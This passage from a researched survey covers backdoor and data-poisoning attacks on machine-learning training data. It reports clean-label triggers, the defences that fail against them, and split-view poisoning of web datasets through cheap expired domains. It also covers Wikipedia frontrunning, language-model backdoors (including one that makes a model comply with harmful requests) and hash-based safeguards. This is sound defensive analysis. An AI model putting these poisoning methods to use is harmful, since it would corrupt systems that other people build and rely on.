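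Yang and colleagues found the same with Checkerboard. In the table below, the first ASR column for each dataset is for the standard pattern, and the second is for a coarser version they designed to survive the filtering.

| Treatment of the pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 ASR, coarser pattern | ImageNet-100 accuracy | ImageNet-100 ASR | ImageNet-100 ASR, coarser pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
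| None | 94.55% | 95.72% | – | 69.94% | 83.76% | – |
| Strong blur | 93.08% | 0.67% | 70.84% | 67.68% | 12.53% | 55.63% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 92.41% | 0.64% | 47.54% | 69.53% | 0.16% | 40.83% |
| Removal of the highest frequencies | 94.90% | 0.55% | 47.91% | 68.85% | 2.33% | 35.91% |
| Averaging over 5 × 5 pixels | 88.41% | 1.18% | 15.30% | 67.53% | 10.53% | 43.64% |

The loss of accuracy varies a lot. Averaging over 5 × 5 pixels lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by six points, as might be expected for pictures only 32 pixels wide, while removing the highest frequencies did not measurably lower it. On the larger ImageNet-100 pictures, JPEG compression almost eliminated the backdoor and lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

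The coarser pattern restored much of the backdoor, and with a stronger trigger at test time its ASR exceeded 70% in all eight cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that these treatments rely on the fine detail of the standard pattern and do not remove the underlying weakness. They are right, but the attacker had to poison five times as many CIFAR-10 images and half of the target class on ImageNet-100, and had to prepare for the filter before contributing any images. These treatments take little effort, so they are worth applying even though an attacker who expects them can partly get around them.

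### Repairing the finished model

A victim who has only the trained model can look for the trigger inside it. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the model choose that class whatever the picture shows. If a backdoor uses a small patch, the pattern for the target class should be much smaller than the others. Zeng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and TABOR, a refinement of the same idea, on a CIFAR-10 model with a Narcissus backdoor, and neither flagged any class. The Narcissus trigger covers the whole picture, and so did the patterns found for the other classes, so no pattern stood out as unusually small. Neural Cleanse missed Checkerboard for the same reason.

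Other methods try to remove the backdoor without identifying it first. Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures and then briefly trains the model on clean data. It relies on the backdoor using its own neurons. In the Narcissus test, fine-pruning only lowered the ASR from 97.1% to between 90.8% and 96.5%, depending on the settings. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a trigger pointing towards the inside of the bird class activates much the same neurons as a real bird, so pruning cannot remove the backdoor without damaging the model's ability to recognise birds.

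I-BAU alternates between finding a pattern that misleads the model on many pictures and training the model to ignore that pattern. One round is usually enough against older backdoor attacks, but the results against Narcissus were erratic even over 100 rounds. In later rounds, some of the patterns I-BAU found looked like recognisable objects from the training data, and the model lost accuracy as it unlearned them. Zeng and colleagues conclude that removing the trigger inevitably harms the model, because the trigger is as persistent as the natural features of the class. This may hold for repairing a trained model, but ASSET later eliminated most of the backdoor with no loss of accuracy by removing poisoned images and training again.

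Repair methods are unreliable against older attacks too. Dunnett and colleagues compared 16 of them in 122,236 experiments covering eight attacks, and most did not clearly improve on fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning, which both date from 2018. I-BAU did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three of their measures. Only two methods, FT-SAM and SAU, were better at removing backdoors, but they reduced accuracy somewhat. Even when a repair stopped the trigger from producing the target label, the model often still misclassified the triggered picture.

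None of the eight attacks in that benchmark used a trigger designed on unrelated images, and the lowest poison rate was 1%, 20 times the rate in the main Narcissus experiment. The Checkerboard tests suggest that the better methods would not do well in harder conditions. FT-SAM lowered Checkerboard's ASR on CIFAR-10 only from 95.72% to 94.81%, and two other repair methods, ANP and D3, left it above 95%. All three kept clean accuracy within one percentage point of the original, so a victim who checked only accuracy would think the repair had worked.

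### Can a detector tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

There may be no general way to detect a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature. In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. Models trained on the result tended to classify other things in hats as cats. But a dataset could plausibly contain many cats in hats without any attack, since people like to take such pictures.

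Their second example involves no poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models predict "deer". An attacker could use either object as a trigger. A detector that flagged every feature with this effect would flag much of what the model is supposed to learn.

Every defence has to assume something, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues list several common assumptions, including that poisoned images form a separate group in the model's features, that the trigger has a certain size or shape, and that poisoned images do not help the model classify clean ones. Clean-label attacks can violate the last assumption, because a poisoned picture of a bird is still useful for learning to recognise birds.

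They propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) measures how strongly, on average, a model favours the given label on pictures with the feature after training on k other pictures that have it. If that measure rises from 1.0 to 1.2 when an eleventh such picture joins the training set, the strength at k = 10 is 0.2. An effective backdoor must have high strength somewhere, because the model goes from ignoring the trigger to obeying it after only a few poisoned examples. And if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, so a defence would have no reason to prefer removing the planted one.

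The defender does not know which feature to measure, so the method searches for the group of pictures where training on each one most improves predictions on the others. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated these effects by training 100,000 small models, mostly on random halves of CIFAR-10. Training on one poisoned picture improves predictions on other poisoned pictures because they share the trigger. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so they ran an approximate search many times and removed the tenth of the training set that turned up most often, or a fifth in one case.

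They tested the method on eight versions of the BadNets and Label-Consistent attacks, with 1.5% to 10% of the data poisoned. Before the defence, the models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered pictures correctly. Afterwards they classified 83% to 85% correctly, almost the same as for clean pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In one case the search failed at first because the dataset contained so much poison that one more poisoned picture made no difference, so its measured strength was near zero. Training the models on smaller samples fixed this.

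Narcissus was not among the eight attacks, and it may not fit the assumption. A model recognises a Narcissus-poisoned bird as a bird even if it has never seen the trigger, so g starts high and has less room to rise. These tests used at least 750 poisoned images, 30 times the 25 used in the main Narcissus experiment. To remove those 25, the defender would have to discard 5,000 pictures. Training 100,000 models is feasible for a small network on CIFAR-10, but not for a model that takes weeks to train once.

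## Datasets scraped from the web: exposure and safeguards

The defences above start with a dataset that already contains poisoned images. In most experiments, the researchers added those images themselves, so the results don't show whether a real attacker could. For datasets collected from the web, researchers have measured what adding them would take, and the cost was low. There is much less evidence on how many images an attacker would need, and almost no evidence that anyone has tried such an attack.

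### How outsiders' images reach a training set

An outsider's picture can enter training data in several ways. Users upload photographs to a service that trains on them, as in the face-recognition example. A company's crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, may copy the picture from a website. The picture may also belong to a public dataset that other people download. This route is the best studied because anyone can examine the dataset.

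The largest public image datasets usually list the web addresses of images rather than containing the images themselves. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, explains in its *Questions, answered* that its datasets list each address with the alt text that a website attached to the picture. LAION downloaded the pictures once, scored how well each one matched its text, and then discarded them, so anyone training on the dataset has to download them again from the original websites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) attributes the practice of distributing addresses instead of images to storage costs, privacy and copyright. The pictures listed in LAION-5B, which has more than five billion entries, would fill several hundred terabytes.

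The maintainer of a web-scraped dataset may check its images years before a user downloads them. The list of web addresses stays the same in the meantime, but whoever controls an address can change the picture it serves.

### Split-view poisoning

Carlini and colleagues use the term split-view poisoning for an attack in which the dataset's maintainer and a later user see different pictures at the same address. An attacker could do this without breaking into a website, by registering a domain name that its owner has stopped renewing and choosing what its old addresses return.

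The researchers checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and what they would cost. The last two columns below give the minimum share of each dataset that $1,000 would have bought, and roughly how many images that is.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
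| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for at most $60 a year at 2023 prices. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. Carlini and colleagues examined COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000. Its creators had taken nearly a year to compile the list, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

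Expired domains are a risk only if people still download the data. To test this, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Narcissus succeeded on the PubFig face dataset with three photographs, but an attacker would need several images of the same person, and the 190 images are scattered over many people. The figures for expired domains measure access to the dataset as a whole, which is easier to get than access to a chosen class.

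### Changing content just before a snapshot

Other datasets do store their content, as periodic copies of a website that anyone can edit. Wikipedia is the main example. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious change made at a random time will rarely end up in a copy. But Carlini and colleagues found that the copying process is regular enough for an attacker to predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. In an attack they call frontrunning, a change made shortly before that moment can enter the copy and stay there even after editors have removed it from the live site.

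The researchers estimated, from records of past copies and corrections and without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could get malicious changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For 35 other languages, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. These figures don't account for the limits on rapid editing and the bans that would stop most attackers much earlier. The weakness mainly affects text, although some image datasets also index pictures from Wikipedia articles.

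### Why captions change the problem

All the labelled datasets in the earlier experiments have a fixed list of classes. Web datasets mostly pair pictures with captions, and models such as CLIP learn from them by contrastive training. One network, f, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another, g, does the same for a text. Training adjusts both so that a picture's list points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's and away from those of other captions. Someone who later wants to classify a picture x writes a description t_i for each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and chooses

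arg max_i f(x) · g(t_i)

which is the class whose description best matches the picture. The classes don't have to exist until then, so an attacker targets a concept instead of a class, by attaching pictures to captions that mention it.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoned Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million captioned pictures. They put a small patch on various photographs and paired them with captions about the target concept. With 300 such pictures, 0.01% of the dataset, the patch made the trained model choose the target about half the time. Pairs of pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78 in the model's internal representations, compared with typically around 0.1 for ordinary pairs.

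The photographs under the patch did not have to show the target. This use of unrelated images is much simpler than the one in Narcissus, because the attacker doesn't need a surrogate model or a search for a pattern. It is effectively a dirty-label attack, since the captions don't match the pictures. An inspector would notice the mismatch in a small labelled dataset, but web captions are often wrong anyway, and nobody reads millions of them. An attacker who can write captions therefore has little need for correct labels or a faint trigger.

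Captions also create a difficulty for the attacker that fixed classes don't. If a patched picture of a truck has a caption about basketball, training can bring the two closer by changing how the image encoder f represents the picture or how the text encoder g represents the caption. Only the first change creates the backdoor. Carlini and Terzis made that change more likely by using many different captions, since the model can adjust its representation of one patch more easily than its representations of hundreds of sentences. The attacker also can't control how people use the model afterwards. The backdoor sometimes worked when the model matched pictures to written descriptions but failed when someone trained a separate classifier on f. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the backdoor as a change to the geometry of the model's representations, and argues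 that defences have to examine these representations as well as the labels.

A split-view attacker can replace pictures but cannot edit the captions in the list. Carlini and colleagues used a private copy of LAION-400M to test whether replacing pictures is enough to poison a model. They substituted an ordinary photograph for 1,000 pictures whose captions mentioned, for example, apples, then checked whether the trained model classified the photograph as an apple. The attack worked for six of the ten photographs they tried. A similar attack, meant to make an image generator's safety filter reject harmless photographs as sexual or otherwise unsafe, worked for nine of ten. LAION's scores for how well each picture matched its caption offered no protection, because they were calculated from the original pictures.

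Each attack used only 0.00025% of the dataset, but the result is limited evidence about backdoors, because each attack changes the model's answer for one known photograph and has no trigger that works on others. In earlier experiments by Carlini and Terzis, this kind of attack succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pictures, whereas the backdoor needed 300 to succeed half the time. The LAION-400M test also used only one model, trained with all twenty attacks at once.

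### A share of the data or a number of images?

The $60 estimate covers 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Narcissus poisoned 25 images in CIFAR-10, or 0.05% of the dataset. The same share of LAION-400M would be 200,000 images. The threat therefore depends largely on whether an attack needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of images.

Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pictures fixed and changed the size of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pictures or 3 million. With 75, it stayed strong until the dataset reached a million pictures, then weakened. The number of poisoned pictures seems to matter most, but a small number can still become too diluted in a large dataset.

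The largest test of whether an attacker needs more poisoned samples as the training set grows used text. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published it in October 2025. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

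The full paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern for two other backdoors, one that made a model switch from English to German and one that made it comply with harmful requests. The language-switching backdoor weakened when training continued on clean text, so an attacker cannot count on poison from early in training lasting to the end. Anthropic also points out that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

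The table puts these results next to the image experiments.

| Attack | Clean training data | Poisoned examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus on CIFAR-10, correct labels | 50,000 pictures | 25 | 0.05% |
| Patch with chosen captions (Carlini and Terzis) | 3 million pictures | 300 | 0.01% |
| One chosen photograph (Carlini and colleagues) | 400 million pictures | 1,000 | 0.00025% |
| Gibberish backdoor, smallest model (Souly and colleagues) | 12 billion tokens of text | 250 | 0.0035% |
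| Gibberish backdoor, largest model (Souly and colleagues) | 260 billion tokens of text | 250 | 0.00016% |

The shares differ by a factor of about 300, but the numbers differ by a factor of only 40. Only the last two rows make a fair comparison, because most of the rows describe different attacks.

The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their proportion because clean examples hardly ever contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model little reason to unlearn it. Clean-label attacks on images may be an exception. A model trained on ten times as many clean images of birds will recognise birds better, and so learn less from the trigger on each poisoned one. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by running Narcissus or Checkerboard with a fixed number of poisoned images in increasingly large datasets.

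Repetition also complicates the comparison. The LAION-400M model made 32 passes over its data, so it had far more chances to learn from the same 25 pictures than a model that makes only one pass.

Buying expired domains is cheap for an attacker under either rule. The table of datasets above shows that $1,000 would have bought about 200,000 images in LAION-400M, a share of the dataset that matches Narcissus's. Getting enough images of the right kind is harder, but the researchers' experiment suggests that it is manageable for common objects. They found ten ImageNet classes for which domains costing no more than $1,000 in total hosted at least 1,000 pictures with a suitable caption. Finding enough images of a rare plant or a private person would be much harder.

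### What a secret training set still protects

Unrelated images make little difference to attacks on a dataset whose image list is public. The attacker can download the same pictures as the victim and train a surrogate model on them, without needing unrelated images as a substitute.

Keeping a training set secret protects it less than researchers once assumed against attacks that use unrelated public images. If a company scrapes photographs for its own plant classifier and never publishes them, an attacker can still use Narcissus or Checkerboard, because neither needs the company's images from classes other than the target. Clean labels are also more useful to the attacker here than in captioned data, because the company assigns the labels itself and will label a poisoned photograph of an orchid correctly.

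Because of secrecy, an attacker still can't know whether the crawler will collect their pictures, which classes the company will use, or how it will process the files. The processing could matter a good deal. By default, the most popular tool for downloading listed images resizes every picture to 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a JPEG at quality 95, according to its documentation on PyPI (*img2dataset*). A faint pattern would have to survive both steps. Quality 95 keeps more detail than the quality-85 compression that defeated the standard Checkerboard trigger, so the resizing may be the bigger obstacle. Neither step would do much against a large visible patch or a pair of sunglasses.

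### Laboratory results and known incidents

Everything described so far took place in experiments. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, and they looked for signs of one by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, for which they had the original files, they found only one such domain, and it belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements. In LAION-400M they found none.

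The second search was less thorough. The original LAION-400M files no longer existed, so the researchers compared CLIP embeddings of the pictures instead. A picture with a faint trigger might have almost the same embedding as the original. They also found 183 million pictures that had changed for various reasons, and could inspect only a sample of the domains. Neither search could find pictures that someone had poisoned before the list existed.

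There seems to be no publicly known, confirmed case of a backdoor planted through scraped images. That is only modest reassurance, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. LAION's experience with a different problem shows how easily rare content can go unnoticed. LAION (2024) reports that it filtered LAION-5B for illegal images before release, but a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory later found links to suspected child abuse images in it. When LAION compared the dataset with lists from child-protection organisations, it found 2,236 suspect links, or 0.000038% of the total. This check was possible because those organisations already knew what to look for, whereas nobody has a comparable list of poisoned images.

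There is better evidence that some people want to poison training data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a campaign that began in January 2026 and says on its website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to corrupted material. According to a participant, the material is computer code with deliberate errors, so the campaign targets language models rather than image classifiers. Landymore says it is not yet clear how many sites will take part or whether AI companies can easily filter the material out.

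The closest case for images is Nightshade, a tool that artists use to alter pictures slightly before posting them, so such pictures are already on the web. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says that the changes make the pictures harder for AI systems to learn from but are almost invisible to people. They are meant to make training on an artist's work less useful, not to plant a hidden trigger, and neither article reports damage to a particular model. TechRadar also suggests that large commercial models are harder targets than the specialised systems of hospitals or banks, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. This fits the image experiments, where the attack is easiest when the attacker supplies much of one class in a small dataset.

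### Hashes and archived copies

The simplest protection against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's exact contents. The maintainer publishes the hash of each original picture, and the downloader discards any file whose hash does not match. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so the check also catches a trigger too faint to see.

Dataset maintainers have partly adopted hash checking. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, and two versions of Conceptual Captions published hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. LAION re-released LAION-5B as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024 and said that the hashes, which it had computed in early 2023, would keep unknown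 images out of training sets.

Published hashes protect only people who check them. According to PyPI, img2dataset computes a hash for each picture by default but does not compare it with the published one unless the user asks. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but only one of the six popular download programs examined for each dataset could verify them. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

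Many users have a reason not to check the hashes of the pictures they download. Websites often resize, crop or recompress their pictures, and any of these changes makes the check fail. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Carlini and colleagues say LAION made its hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

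A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of the data. Carlini and colleagues reject it because attackers can alter a picture without changing its perceptual hash. A more basic weakness is that it is designed to ignore small changes, including the faint triggers in this literature.

The type of hash matters less. Carlini and colleagues say the LAION datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes, while LAION describes its own as MD5, an older and weaker type. An attacker can create two files with the same MD5 hash, but has no practical way to match the hash of someone else's picture. MD5 should therefore stop a person who buys an old domain, though it might not stop one who prepared both versions of the picture before LAION indexed the harmless one. *Trainwreck* (2023), which presents an attack that damages a classifier's overall accuracy, goes beyond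 this known weakness when it warns that attackers may easily make a poisoned file match an existing MD5 hash.

Archiving the pictures themselves would avoid the problem of changing websites. Everyone would train on the files that the maintainer checked, and no harmless picture would drop out. *Trainwreck* recommends keeping a copy that is guaranteed to be clean and comparing the training data with it. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which documents a small photographic dataset, describes storage that derives a file's address from its contents. Any change to the file changes its address, so nobody can replace it unnoticed. It is easy to store a small dataset this way, but for billions of pictures that belong to other people, the storage costs and the copyright and privacy concerns that led maintainers to publish lists still apply.

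The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the study by Carlini and colleagues, but its reviewers objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers agreed and replied that these checks were missing from every large dataset released in the previous decade. Both points are fair. Split-view poisoning is an ordinary security failure with a known remedy, but the checks discard enough data that people often leave them off.

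Defences against frontrunning give editors time to undo a malicious change before it reaches the dataset. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, about 90% of articles would be safe from a change that editors undo within two and a half hours. Holding each copy for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections would catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% if copies were held for five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the procedure. Both defences also depend on somebody noticing the malicious change, and an editor has no reason to undo a replacement photograph that looks the same as the old one.

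### Pictures poisoned before anyone indexed them

Hashes and archives do not help if the picture was already poisoned when the maintainer first saw it, because the maintainer would record the hash of the poisoned file and every later download would match. The single contributor can get around both safeguards this way, and so can anyone who posts altered pictures on their own website and waits for a crawler.

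Provenance records, which document where each picture came from and who has changed it, are useful mainly after someone discovers an attack. If the victim finds one poisoned picture, they can use the records to find and remove every picture from that source, then retrain the model. The records do not show which pictures are poisoned, and a malicious contributor's record can be completely accurate.

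A limit on how many pictures one source may supply seems more promising, but it works better against attacks that need a share of the dataset than against those that need a fixed number of pictures. Suppose a dataset of 400 million pictures accepts at most 1,000 from any one website. An attacker who needs 0.05% of the dataset, or 200,000 pictures, must control at least 200 websites, while one who needs only 25 pictures can supply them all from a single website. Limiting what each source may supply within a class would help more, because it would prevent one person from supplying all the pictures of a plant species or most of the 520 that Checkerboard needed on ImageNet-100. It cannot help where each contributor is a separate class, as in face recognition, and an attacker can evade it by opening several accounts if the service doesn't check identities.

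Carlini and colleagues mention a related idea for general web crawls, trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites at once. The rule would also exclude most personal photographs and pictures of unusual things, since few of those appear in more than one place.

A trusted reference set, such as the one ASSET uses, is the only one of these safeguards that might identify a picture poisoned from the start. To be sure the reference pictures are clean, a company could photograph a thousand plants itself or use an archive it has reason to trust. But such detectors had mixed results even on small datasets, and web-scale collections are far larger and more varied.

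### Official guidance

Government guidance concentrates on the parts of the problem that established security methods can solve. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, together with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published the non-binding guidance *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), lists defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers.

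It recommends using reliable sources, recording where data comes from in a signed log that allows additions but no silent changes, checking hashes whenever data is stored or moved, and requiring everyone who revises a dataset to sign their revision. If an organisation permanently resizes or crops a picture, it should store the result as a new entry and document the change. This would prevent harmless mismatches inside the organisation, but not on the websites where the pictures come from.

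The guidance also warns organisations not to assume that web-scale datasets are clean. Before accepting a dataset, they should verify, as far as possible, that it contains no malicious material. Most published detectors could not verify this for a clean-label attack with 25 poisoned images. The guidance also suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. A supplier who has never noticed the poison can honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only data known to be compromised. A certificate about training data would also remain true if an insider later altered the finished model, as in the attack of Lv and colleagues.

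The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes clean-label poisoning in AI 100-2, its 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning, as an attack in which the attacker has no control over the labels. It thus recognises that correct labels do not prove that data is clean. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of the advice law for high-risk systems by requiring measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. The article does not prescribe a method or specify how few poisoned images a provider must be able to detect.
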